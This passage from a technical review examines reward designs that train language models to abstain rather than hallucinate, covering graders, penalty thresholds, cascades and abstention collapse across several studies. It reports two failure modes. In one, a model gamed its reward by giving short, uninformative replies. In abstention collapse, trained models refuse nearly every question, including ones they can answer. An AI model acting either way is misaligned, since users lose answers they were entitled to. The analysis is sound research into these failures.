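If fresh samples make knowledge labels unnecessary, adding the labels to the three-outcome reward should not help. Wei and colleagues tested this by changing the reward for questions labelled before training as outside the model's knowledge. For these questions, abstaining earned 1 and any other reply earned −1. All other questions kept the usual rewards of 1, 0 and −1.

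| Reward | Average truthfulness without labels | Average truthfulness with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two-valued | 4.5 | 11.7 |
| Three-outcome | 25.6 | 23.2 |

The labels helped the two-valued reward, which otherwise never gives an abstention a higher reward than a wrong answer. With the three-outcome reward, they slightly lowered scores on all four benchmarks, most of all on CRAG, where the score fell from 37.2 to 32.7. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the labels being static, so they don't reflect changes in what the model knows during training.

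The details fit that explanation. The average hallucination rate hardly changed, from 18.8% to 18.9%, so the loss came from correct answers, which fell from 44.4% to 42.1% of all questions. A stale label would cause this drop because, if the model learns to answer a question still labeled "out of knowledge", it gets a reward of −1 for the right answer.

But the experiment changes the rewards as well as introducing a stored label. On the labelled questions, the reward for abstaining goes from 0 to 1 and the reward for a correct answer goes from 1 to −1. A milder version could have kept the reward of 1 for correct answers everywhere and raised only the reward for abstaining. The experiment also had no version that refreshed the labels during training, which would be needed to separate the harm done by old labels from the harm done by labels in general. This would have been feasible, since relabelling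 all 656 questions would have taken about 168,000 replies each time. The difference of 2.4 points is also small, and Wei and colleagues don't report how much results vary between repeated runs.

*KARL* comes close to the missing experiment. One of its variants recomputes the label for every group, counting a question as known if at least one of the sampled replies is correct. Abstaining on a known question gets a reward of −1, the same as a wrong answer, while abstaining on any other question gets 1. Llama trained this way gave 36.0% correct and 14.0% wrong answers on NaturalQuestions, a difference of 22.0 points, compared with 23.4 for the plain three-outcome reward in the same study. A fresh label therefore did about as well as no label. This is consistent with staleness being the problem, but *KARL* did not run GRPO with an old label, and its rewards differ from those of Wei and colleagues.

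The experiments support the conclusion that a trainer who uses the three-outcome reward can skip the labelling step without losing anything. It is less certain whether old labels do serious damage.

### Training on stored comparisons

Wei and colleagues also compared GRPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on stored pairs of a better and a worse reply. The worse reply was always a wrong answer. The better reply was "I don't know" for questions labelled as outside the model's knowledge, and a correct answer for the rest. Llama's average truthfulness score was −10.1 after it was trained once on these pairs.

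Rebuilding the pairs after each round of training raised truthfulness to −4.4, −0.1 and then 12.6 over the first three rounds, but truthfulness fell to −2.0 in the fourth. The three-outcome reward with GRPO reached 25.6.

Fresh samples are probably part of the reason, but DPO and GRPO also train on different comparisons. If the model gets a question right once in 256 tries, DPO only compares a correct answer with a wrong one, so it never trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer on that question. GRPO compares "I don't know" with a wrong answer whenever a group contains both.

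RLKF lies somewhere in between. Xu and colleagues sample several answers to each question and turn them into preferences by a rule like this one:

1. If every sampled answer is correct, prefer a correct answer to a refusal.
2. If only some are correct, prefer a correct answer to a wrong one.
3. If none is correct, prefer a refusal to a wrong answer.

A reward model learns from these pairs to score replies, and PPO then trains the language model to produce replies that score highly. PPO samples new replies during training, but the reward model still reflects which questions the language model could answer before PPO began.

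The 2024 RLKF results rank the methods in the opposite order from Wei and colleagues' later results. One baseline was PPO with the same fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 that later did well for Wei and colleagues. On arithmetic questions, Llama-2-Chat 7B trained this way gave 27.6% correct and 32.4% wrong answers, little better than the same model with a cautious prompt. RLKF, which is based on stored judgements, did clearly better, with 31.9% correct and 11.9% wrong.

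Several differences could explain the reversal. Xu and colleagues used PPO instead of GRPO, an older model, and a single pass through the data with a batch size of one. Arithmetic also suits a reward model because the difficulty is visible in the question, much more than it is in a question about an obscure film. After RLKF, the model refused multiplication and division more often, and addition and subtraction less often. The reward model also learned from 10,000 arithmetic questions, whereas the CRAG training set has 656. The payoffs alone evidently don't guarantee a good result, and neither study shows which difference matters most.

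### The grader moves the threshold

Without knowledge labels, a person or program still has to judge whether each sampled answer is correct. With a three-outcome reward, mistakes in these judgments shift the answering threshold.

Suppose the grader wrongly rejects a share f of correct answers but never accepts a wrong one. An answer then earns 1 with probability p × (1 − f), and answering is worthwhile only when

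p > t / (1 − f)

At λ = 1, a grader that rejects 20% of correct answers raises the threshold from 50% to 62.5%. One that rejects half of them raises it to 100%, and the model does best by never answering. A grader that accepts every correct answer but also 20% of wrong ones lowers the threshold to 37.5%, so the model answers more often. With a two-valued reward for accuracy, a grader that rejects correct answers slows learning but never gives abstaining a higher expected reward than answering.

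Wei and colleagues saw something like this when they replaced the language model that graded answers during training with a rule-based checker. On CRAG, the trained model had a hallucination rate of 3.6% and a truthfulness of −3.6, which means it gave practically no correct answers and declined about 96% of the questions. With the language model as grader, truthfulness was 37.2.

An exact-match checker would reject "about 330 metres" when the reference is "330 m", so a high rate of false rejections probably caused the drop. Wei and colleagues don't report the checker's error rate. They conclude that a good grader matters as much as the design of the reward, and the size of the drop strongly supports this.

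A trained model might also have learned to give answers that one particular grader favors, so Wei and colleagues regraded the finished models' CRAG answers with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Gemma-3-27B-Instruct, which come from other developers. The three-outcome model scored 35.6 and 39.7 for truthfulness, close to the original 37.2, and R-Tuning remained well behind at 14.9 and 18.0. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on the quirks of one grader. But all three graders are language models and could make some of the same mistakes.

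*TIAR* calls the grader the bottleneck of its method. It used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both to assign rewards in training and to evaluate the results. *AbstentionBench* had found that this model's judgements were 82.3% accurate against human ones. At that error rate, the threshold that the trained model learns may differ noticeably from the one the trainer chose.

### Paying abstentions as much as correct answers

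A two-valued reward can also teach abstention if it gives abstentions the same score as correct answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses such a reward, called binary retrieval-augmented reward. A language model compares each reply with documents found by a search. The reply earns 0 if it contains any factual error and 1 if it contains none, so "I don't know" earns 1.

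By the threshold formula, this is a poor design. Abstaining earns as much as a correct answer, so the threshold t is 100% and the reward never discourages an unnecessary "I don't know". In a GRPO group with two correct, four wrong and two abstaining replies, the correct and abstaining replies each have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones have −1. If all the replies are correct or abstaining, every advantage is zero.

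What keeps the model answering is the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which here is the model before this training. If training could find the best compromise between the two, the probability of each reply would be proportional to

reference probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the weight of the drift penalty. All replies without errors are multiplied by the same factor, so wrong answers lose probability while correct answers and abstentions keep their proportions to each other. The conference version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2026) states this as a theoretical result, that the method preserves the distribution of error-free replies.

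This is enough to produce selective abstention. Suppose the reference model says "I don't know" 10% of the time on two questions, and answers one correctly 60% of the time and the other 2% of the time. If training removed all the wrong answers, the model would answer the first question about 86% of the time and the second about 17%. It would abstain more on the harder question because it gave fewer correct answers there before training. A model that never abstained before training would not learn to do so. Chen and colleagues note that their starting models could already express uncertainty.

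The method removed many errors, but far from all. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on PopQA (questions about facts on people and things) and GPQA (difficult science questions).

| | PopQA before | PopQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| Accuracy when answering | 22.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 60.9% |

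After training, the model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. The figures imply that correct answers on PopQA fell only from about 20% to 18% of all questions, while wrong answers fell by 44 per hundred questions. When instructed to answer every question, the model was slightly more accurate on both sets than before training, so it had not lost the knowledge behind the answers it withheld.

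The reward also applies to long texts, where a model can leave out a doubtful claim instead of declining the whole request. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

Chen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison of stored and fresh data than the DPO comparison above. They used VeriScore, an automatic measure of factual support, to train Qwen3-8B in two ways. DPO on replies collected once from the original model reduced the average hallucination rate on the two question sets from 60.6% to 57.2%. Reinforcement learning on fresh replies, with VeriScore as the reward, reduced it to 42.3%. The binary reward reduced it to 27.6%.

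A weakness of this method is that it has no confidence threshold and has to rely on the weight of the drift penalty, β, instead. With β at 0.001, the model earned high rewards by writing very short, uninformative replies, which seldom contain errors. Tripling β stopped this. But β has no simple relation to how bad an error is, and a trainer can't calculate the value that corresponds to a given confidence threshold. On PopQA, the trained model still gave more wrong answers than correct ones, so at a penalty of λ = 1 it would have scored higher by declining every question.

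## How answer and error rates move when the payoffs change

Telling a model about a penalty does little to make it cautious. Mohamadi and colleagues told eleven leading models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, that "I don't know" would score zero, and that they should maximize their expected score. On GSM8K, the models almost never abstained, even at a penalty of 100. On MedQA, which has 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained, although they got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. A few models did respond to the penalty on GPQA. GPT-4o declined 5% of those questions when the prompt mentioned no penalty and 21% when the penalty was 100, at which a model should answer only if it is 99% confident.

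Putting the penalty into the training reward has a much larger effect. Mohamadi and colleagues call this Reinforced Hesitation. The penalty is almost the only difference between the small models they compare.

### Puzzles, mathematics and medicine

The first test used logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Each puzzle has five to seven inhabitants, and the model has to use their statements about one another to work out who is a knight and who is a knave. There are at least 32 possible answers, so a random guess rarely succeeds.

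With no penalty, Qwen3-1.7B learned to solve about 84% of the puzzles and got nearly all the others wrong, almost never abstaining. With λ = 1, it solved 77.5% and declined 19.5%, leaving about 3% wrong. Its accuracy on the puzzles it answered rose to about 95% at λ = 1, 97% at λ = 2 and over 99% at λ = 10. At λ = 20, the model ended up declining every puzzle.

Models with penalties from 1 to 10 declined 60–95% of the hard puzzles and only 5–15% of the easy ones. But the hard puzzles were hard partly because they needed longer reasoning. Replies were limited to 4,096 tokens, and the prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if it couldn't find the answer in time. Of 44 abstentions that Mohamadi and colleagues examined, 59% mentioned time or effort, with phrases such as "This is taking too long". So p is the chance of solving the puzzle within the limit, and a model with more room to reason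 would probably decline fewer puzzles.

They then trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives averages over 16 replies to each of 2,538 problems.

| λ | Correct | Abstaining | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
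| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

The first increase in the penalty loses by far the fewest correct answers for each error avoided. Raising λ from 0 to 1 removes about five wrong answers per hundred problems and loses less than one correct answer. Raising it from 5 to 10 removes 2.5 wrong answers and loses 19 correct ones, or nearly eight for each error avoided. That is still worthwhile if a wrong answer really does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

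Depending on the penalty, between 10% and 21% of the remaining errors were correct answers marked wrong only because their notation differed from the reference.

Medical questions test knowledge more than reasoning. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of short multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They also tested the models on MedQA, which was not used in training and whose questions include long descriptions of patients.

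| λ | Threshold | MedMCQA coverage | MedMCQA accuracy when answering | MedQA coverage | MedQA accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 50.1% | 100% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 53.8% | 59.3% | 75.6% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 21.1% | 75.5% | 26.0% | 72.8% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 7.3% | 87.0% | 5.6% | 85.7% |

At λ = 10, the model declined more than 99% of the questions in both sets.

The same penalty affects the two models' answer rates very differently. At λ = 5, the mathematics model still answers 87% of its problems, while the medical model answers about 7% of MedMCQA. The medical model gets only half the questions right to begin with, and few of its answers are likely enough to be correct that they justify risking the penalty.

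Before the penalty training, raising the penalty stated in the medical prompts from 1 to 5 lowered the abstention rate slightly, from 6.6% to 5.9%, although a higher penalty should raise it. The prompts also stated the penalty during training, but this result suggests that stating it had little effect by itself.

### Which questions the models give up

Under Chow's rule, raising λ from 1 to 2 raises the threshold from 50% to 66.7%. A model that follows the rule should therefore switch from answering to abstaining on exactly the questions where its chance of being right is between those two values.

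Mohamadi and colleagues report enough for a rough check of whether penalized models decline questions they would otherwise get wrong. For each penalized model, they collected the questions it declined in at least half of its 16 replies, then measured the λ = 0 model's accuracy on them. On MATH, the λ = 0 model was right 88.5% of the time overall, but only 33.6% of the time on the 154 problems that the λ = 1 model declined and 41.4% on the 200 that the λ = 2 model declined.

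Suppose that each model declines every problem declined by the model with the next lower λ, plus some others. Going from λ = 1 to λ = 2 then adds 46 declined problems. The λ = 0 model correctly answers about 52 of the problems declined at λ = 1 and about 83 of those declined at λ = 2, so it gets about 31 of the added 46 right, or 68%. The table below shows the same calculation for the other steps.

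| Change in λ | Range predicted by Chow's rule | MATH | MedMCQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0–50% | 34% | 38% | 36% |
| 1 to 2 | 50–67% | 68% | 52% | 49% |
| 2 to 5 | 67–83% | 77% | 75% | 74% |
| 5 to 10 | 83–91% | 87% | – | – |

Eight of the ten figures are inside the predicted range, and the other two miss it by about one percentage point. This is a surprisingly close fit for models that were trained separately. If the models abstained at random, every MATH figure would be near 88% and every medical figure near 50%.

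This check is limited because Mohamadi and colleagues don't report how much the sets of declined questions overlap, and an average inside the range can hide mistakes in both directions. In their puzzle examples, the λ = 10 model always declined two puzzles that the λ = 0 model solved in 86–88% of its attempts, which is correct for a threshold of 91%. But it also mistakenly declined three other puzzles about 70–80% of the time, although the λ = 0 model solved them in at least 98% of its attempts.

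The λ = 10 medical model also looks somewhat too cautious. Mohamadi and colleagues explain its near-total refusal by noting that no medical model reached 90.9% accuracy when answering. But those accuracies are averages over all the questions each model answered. The λ = 5 model declined all but 225 of the 4,183 MedMCQA questions, and by the same arithmetic the λ = 0 model got about 93% of those 225 right. By Chow's rule, the λ = 10 model should have answered them, though it lost very little by declining because each answer would have earned only about 0.3 points on average.

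### No single payoff is best

Mohamadi and colleagues also scored each model under the other penalties. On the puzzles, the λ = 0 model averaged 0.84 points when errors carried no penalty and −2.36 when each error lost 20 points. The λ = 10 model averaged 0.56 points under the 20-point penalty. The results were closer on MATH, where they came from a single reply per problem.

| Model trained at | Scored at λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
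|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0.890 | 0.781 | 0.671 | 0.344 | −0.202 |
| λ = 1 | 0.883 | 0.818 | 0.753 | 0.558 | 0.233 |
| λ = 2 | 0.868 | 0.809 | 0.749 | 0.571 | 0.273 |
| λ = 5 | 0.841 | 0.785 | 0.729 | 0.561 | 0.282 |
| λ = 10 | 0.640 | 0.615 | 0.591 | 0.516 | 0.392 |

The model trained at the matching penalty scores highest in three of the five columns. In the other two, a model trained at a neighbouring penalty scores higher by 0.01 or less. Mohamadi and colleagues chose the saved version of each model by its score on these same problems at the penalty it was trained with, so the comparison slightly favours the matching models.

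The models differ most at the extremes. A model trained without a penalty does badly when errors are heavily penalized, and the λ = 10 model abstains too often when the penalty is small. The models trained at λ = 1, 2 and 5 are nearly interchangeable on MATH, so someone who expects a penalty in that range could train just one.

Wei and colleagues instead varied the reward for abstaining, setting it to −0.5, 0 or 0.5 while keeping 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. These rewards correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, or to penalties of one-third, 1 and 3 on the λ scale. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's results on CRAG. Each of the last three columns gives a total score, using the same values for correct and wrong answers but a different value for abstentions.

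| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstaining | Score if an abstention counts −0.5 | If it counts 0 | If it counts 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 23.1 | 30.8 | 38.5 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 25.2 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 17.9 | 34.7 | 51.6 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the neutral reward strikes the best balance. It scores highest when an abstention counts as 0, their default, but that is the same value the neutral reward gives an abstention in training. If an abstention is worth half a correct answer, the positive reward scores highest. The two tie when an abstention is worth about a quarter of a correct answer.

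When the score gave abstention other weights, the neutral-reward model came first each time. That test compared it with R-Tuning and other baselines but left out the models with the other two rewards.

The neutral reward also scores best when abstentions count −0.5, even though the negative reward matches that payoff. Compared with the negative reward, it gives 7.5 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and only 1.1 fewer correct ones. Even a user who dislikes abstentions would probably accept that tradeoff.

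### Passing declined questions to a bolder model

Since models with different penalties decline different questions, Mohamadi and colleagues combined them in what they call a cascade:

1. The λ = 10 model gets the question first.
2. If it answers, the cascade returns that answer and stops.
3. If it declines, the question goes to the λ = 5 model, then to those trained at 2, 1 and 0.
4. If all five decline, the cascade returns "I don't know".

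The most cautious model goes first because its answers are the most reliable. On MATH, it answers about 66% of the problems, so 34% need a second query, and 12% need a third. The average is 1.58 queries per problem.

| Method on MATH | Correct | Abstaining | Wrong | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 alone | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 1 |
| λ = 1 alone | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 1 |
| Cascade from 10 to 1 | 88.5% | 4.6% | 6.9% | 1.53 |
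| Cascade from 10 to 0 | 90.0% | 0.1% | 10.0% | 1.58 |
| λ = 0, most common of 16 answers | 91.1% | 0.1% | 8.9% | 16 |

The full cascade gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the λ = 0 model alone. Majority voting, which samples 16 answers and returns the most common one, does slightly better but needs ten times as many queries. On the puzzles, the cascade got 88.1% right and about 11.5% wrong, with an average of 2.2 queries.

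The last model in the chain undoes much of the cascade's caution, adding 1.4 correct answers and 3.1 wrong ones per hundred problems. Including it makes sense only if the penalty for an error is below about half a point. Without it, the cascade gives 0.9 more correct answers and 0.6 more wrong ones than the λ = 1 model alone, which is a small gain for training and storing three more models, at least on MATH.

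Self-cascading, a version that needs only one model, asks the same model again whenever it declines. On the puzzles, allowing up to 64 attempts raised the λ = 1 model's share of correct answers from 77.5% to 92.5% and cut its abstentions from 19.5% to 0.5%. Of the 19 abstentions per hundred puzzles that retrying eliminated, about 15 became correct answers. Many of the abstentions evidently came from one unlucky line of reasoning on a puzzle the model could solve. On MATH, allowing up to 16 attempts gave 90.3% correct answers with an average of 1.43 queries per problem.

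### When the model never tries abstaining

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) also kept the rewards for correct and wrong answers at 1 and −1 and varied the reward for abstaining. They trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B on MedMCQA, with "I don't know" as a fifth option.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite correct | Granite wrong | Granite abstaining | Qwen correct | Qwen wrong | Qwen abstaining |
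|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 6% | 78% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

The first row is what Chow's rule predicts, because even a blind guess among the four real options is right 25% of the time.

Granite's abstention rate then rose from 7% to 78% in a single step. A big jump is plausible because Granite gets about half of the questions right, so a 50% threshold may split them near the middle. The final jump to 100% is harder to justify, because at the previous setting Granite answered 21% of the questions and got 71% of those right, which is above the new threshold of 65%.

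The test set has only about 100 questions, so a result near 50% has a standard error of about five points. How much the training helped Qwen is also unclear. Before training, with the fifth option available, Qwen already answered 65.4% of questions correctly and 27.3% incorrectly, a difference of 38 points. After training with a reward of 0 for abstaining, the difference was 29 points. Training with a reward of 0.3 for abstaining did raise Qwen's average reward under that scoring, from about 0.40 to 0.50.

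On MATH, where the model has to write its own answer, Granite abstained too rarely for the reward to reinforce abstaining. Before training, it said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its replies, so with eight replies per question, only about one group in 400 would include an abstention. After training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, Granite solved 66% of the problems, got 34% wrong and never abstained. *KARL* reports the same failure to explore after training on accuracy alone.

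Jha and colleagues tried to fix it by fine-tuning the model on examples of abstaining before reinforcement learning. In one version, they replaced a random 30% of the target answers with "I don't know". In the other, they followed R-Tuning and replaced the target answers to questions the model had got wrong.

| Training on MATH | Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
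| Reinforcement learning only | −0.25 | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0% |
| Random abstention examples first | −0.5 | 35.0% | 26.0% | 39.0% |
| R-Tuning examples first | −0.5 | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% |

The examples taught the model to abstain, but it also lost many correct answers. Jha and colleagues compare the random version with the untrained model and find that it gave half as many wrong answers but lost about ten points of accuracy. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, it gave 31 fewer correct answers and eight fewer wrong ones per hundred problems. That trade is worthwhile only if, relative to abstaining, a wrong answer loses almost four times as much as a correct answer gains. With a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, it loses only a third as much.

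The paper attributes the R-Tuning version's poor result to its starting point. After the supervised stage, about 60% of the model's replies were "I don't know", compared with about 30% in the random version, and reinforcement learning didn't correct this.

### Labelling the questions as answerable

Some questions are unanswerable, such as those with a false premise. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-3B to decline such questions and explain what is missing. Their reward uses a label that marks each training question as answerable or unanswerable. Unlike a label for whether the model knows the answer, this label describes the question itself, so it doesn't go out of date as the model learns.

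On an answerable question, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earns 0.3, plus 0.7 for a correct explanation, and attempting an answer earns 0. The model isn't told whether a question is answerable, so it has to judge how likely the question is to be unanswerable.

Liang and colleagues varied the payoff for declining an answerable question. Suppose a model would be right 60% of the time if the question had an answer, and would explain the problem correctly 80% of the time if it had none. The ideal policy is then to decline when the probability that the question is unanswerable exceeds a threshold, which depends on the payoff and is given in the second column of the table. The other columns give the measured results.

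| Payoff for declining an answerable question | Decline if the chance of "unanswerable" exceeds | Correct, answerable questions | Declined, answerable questions | Declined, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| −0.5 | 56% | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| −1 | 65% | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

The first half-point of penalty has a large effect in the expected direction. The second half-point reduces unnecessary refusals a little more, but it also raises refusals on unanswerable questions, which the calculation predicts should fall. Each setting has only one result, so the rise may be chance variation between training runs.

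Liang and colleagues say that the final model keeps its performance on answerable questions, and it does beat the untrained model's 48.8%. But a version trained without any unanswerable questions got 67.5% of the answerable ones right. Learning to decline therefore reduced correct answers by about ten per hundred answerable questions. Only the unanswerable questions push the model to abstain, because on answerable ones a wrong answer earns more than "I don't know".

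### Why the size of the response varies

When the payoffs change, answer and error rates almost always move in the direction Chow's rule predicts, but the size of the change is much less consistent. At a threshold of 50%, Granite declined 78% of the MedMCQA questions after reinforcement learning alone. When it was first trained on R-Tuning examples and then with the same reward, it declined 7%, and that share stayed between 4% and 8% whether abstaining earned −0.5 or 0.1. On MATH, the same two-stage method made Granite decline 81% of the problems at a threshold of only 37.5%.

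Group normalization can weaken the effect of changing the penalty for wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a group contains only two distinct rewards, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. If four of eight replies are wrong and four abstain, the wrong replies get an advantage of −1 and the abstentions get 1, whether the penalty λ is 1 or 10. The penalty's size matters only in groups that contain correct, wrong and abstaining replies, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare in their training runs.

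The distortion is easiest to see in the extreme case of two replies per group, where no group could contain all three outcomes. An abstention would get 1 when paired with a wrong answer and −1 when paired with a correct one. Training would therefore favour abstaining whenever wrong answers were more common than correct ones, which puts the threshold at 50% whatever the penalty.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained without this division, which may be one reason their models track the thresholds so well. Wei and colleagues kept it, and the abstention rate still rose from 15% to 34% as the reward for abstaining increased, so the signal doesn't vanish completely in larger groups.

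The model's accuracy also changes during training, and the threshold doesn't determine which accuracy to compare it with. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied rewards that let a model choose between a safe payoff and a risky attempt. In one of their seven test settings, Qwen2.5-1.5B could abstain on grade-school mathematics problems. It was right on 70.1% of the training problems when it answered. At that accuracy, answering and abstaining have the same average payoff when λ is about 2.3.

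In all seven settings, when attempting an answer initially had a higher average payoff than saying "I don't know", no run ended with the model no longer attempting answers. When attempting had a slightly lower payoff, some runs still recovered because the model got better at the task before it stopped trying. Bottman and Oblomkov confirmed this explanation on a logic task by rewarding attempts at random, at the model's initial success rate, so that getting better at the task couldn't raise the payoff. With this random reward, the model stopped attempting answers in every run where attempting started with the lower average payoff.

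## Why training can end in refusing every question

Two of the puzzle-solving models that Mohamadi and colleagues trained stopped answering almost entirely, and only one recovered. The model trained with a penalty of λ = 20 was declining every puzzle by the end of training. The model trained with λ = 10 was declining 97% of the easy puzzles by about step 80. By step 300 it declined only 10% of them, but it still declined nearly all the hard ones.

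The λ = 20 run is an example of abstention collapse, in which training ends with the model declining nearly every question, including ones it can answer. Refusing everything can be the right response to a harsh penalty if the model isn't sure enough of any answer, but it wasn't here, because the λ = 10 model scores higher than the λ = 20 model even when each error loses 20 points.

Mohamadi and colleagues take the spike and recovery at λ = 10 as a sign that the model was learning when to abstain rather than losing its ability to solve puzzles. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the λ = 20 model never recovered.

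### The reward and the pull back fade together

Che and colleagues give a mathematical account of collapse. Suppose a model starts each reply by choosing whether to answer, and answers with probability a. Its expected reward is g = (1 + λ)p − λ if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so its overall expected reward for the question is a × g.

Training changes a through its log-odds, v = ln(a/(1 − a)). A small change in v changes a by a(1 − a) times as much, so the reward pushes v with a force of

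a(1 − a) × g

The factor a(1 − a) is largest when the model answers half the time and approaches zero when it almost always or almost never answers.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A trainer might expect it to stop a model that starts out answering 88% of the time from ending up at zero. But the KL penalty pulls v back towards its starting value, v₀, with a force of

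a(1 − a) × β × (v₀ − v)

where β is the weight of the penalty. The same factor appears again. This happens because the penalty is an average over the trained model's own replies. Once hardly any of those replies are answers, a small change in the answer rate barely changes the average.

The table shows these forces for a hard question, which the model gets right 25% of the time, and an easy one, which it gets right 95% of the time. The penalty λ is 4.5, which sets a threshold of 82%, and β is 0.01. A positive number means a push towards answering.

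| Answer rate | a(1 − a) | Reward, hard question | Reward, easy question | KL pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% (start) | 0.106 | −0.33 | 0.077 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.78 | 0.18 | 0.0050 |
| 10% | 0.09 | −0.28 | 0.065 | 0.0038 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | −0.031 | 0.0072 | 0.00065 |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | −0.0031 | 0.00072 | 0.00009 |

At an answer rate of 0.1%, the reward's push on either question is 250 times weaker than at 50%. The KL penalty's pull back toward the starting model is more than 50 times weaker, even though the model is now much farther from it. With eight replies per question, 99.2% of the groups would contain only abstentions, and the model would learn nothing from them.

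Che and colleagues prove that a model with a separate parameter for every question does not collapse into refusing them all. Its answer rate falls on hard questions and rises on easy ones, as it should. A language model uses the same parameters for all questions, so training on one question can change its answer rate on others. Suppose that 80% of the training questions are hard and 20% are easy, and that the model cannot yet tell them apart. Answering a hard question loses 3.125 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.725. Since there are also four times as many hard questions, they push the shared tendency to answer down about 17 times as strongly as the easy ones push it up.

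Average reward can rise steadily while a model collapses into refusing every question. With this mix, a model that answers everything loses 2.4 points per question, one that refuses everything earns 0, and one that answers only the easy questions earns the best possible score, 0.145. A collapse therefore raises the average reward from −2.4 to 0, which is 94% of the way to the best score. Che and colleagues show that the remaining loss during a collapse shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time, which looks like a normal learning curve. A trainer could spot the failure immediately by tracking coverage, the share of questions the model answers.

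### What a collapse requires

Che and colleagues identify three conditions, and in the class of models they analyse, removing any one of them prevents the collapse:

- Answering every question loses points on average, which means that the model's average chance of being right is below the answering threshold.
- The decision to answer depends on parameters that all the questions share. The model's internal signal of how easy a question is can also take only a limited range of values.
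- Abstaining is one of the actions that the model chooses between during training. Their proposed remedy removes this condition by having the model answer everything and report its confidence.

Because of the limited range, once the shared tendency to answer has dropped, the model can start answering easy questions again only by giving its signal of easiness much more weight. The easy questions push that weight up weakly, so it grows very slowly. In this theory, refusal therefore lasts for a long stretch of training but is not permanent.

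Independent measurements suggest that models share this decision across questions. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated how much a training update on one class of problems changes a model's verdicts on another class. On a logic task, the effect was about as large as that of an update on the same class (a ratio of 1.03). For two models that judge computer programs, the ratios before reinforcement learning were 0.89 and 0.99.

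Losing points on average is also common. When the *AA-Omniscience* benchmark came out in 2025, 33 of its 36 models scored no higher than a model that declines every question. Che and colleagues argue that training such models on similar questions at λ = 1 would at first push them towards refusal, if they already decline questions below some level of confidence. The newest top models score far above zero at that penalty, but not always at higher ones.

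A heavier KL penalty could in principle outweigh the reward gained by refusing every question. In the example above, moving from an answer rate of 88% to zero adds about 2.1 to the KL divergence, which lowers the objective by 0.02 points at β = 0.01. The same move raises the reward by about 2.1 points, a hundred times as much. For a simulated model based on leaderboard results, Che and colleagues find that β would have to exceed 0.116 to prevent this if the model starts out answering 88% of the time. They put typical values of β between 0.001 and 0.05.

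Reversing the direction of the KL penalty would help more. If it averaged over the starting model's replies, a model that never answered would incur an unlimited penalty, so the answer rate could not fall to zero. Standard practice averages over the replies of the model being trained instead. Trainers often add a bonus for varied output to keep a model exploring, but this bonus fades along with the reward, so it doesn't help either.

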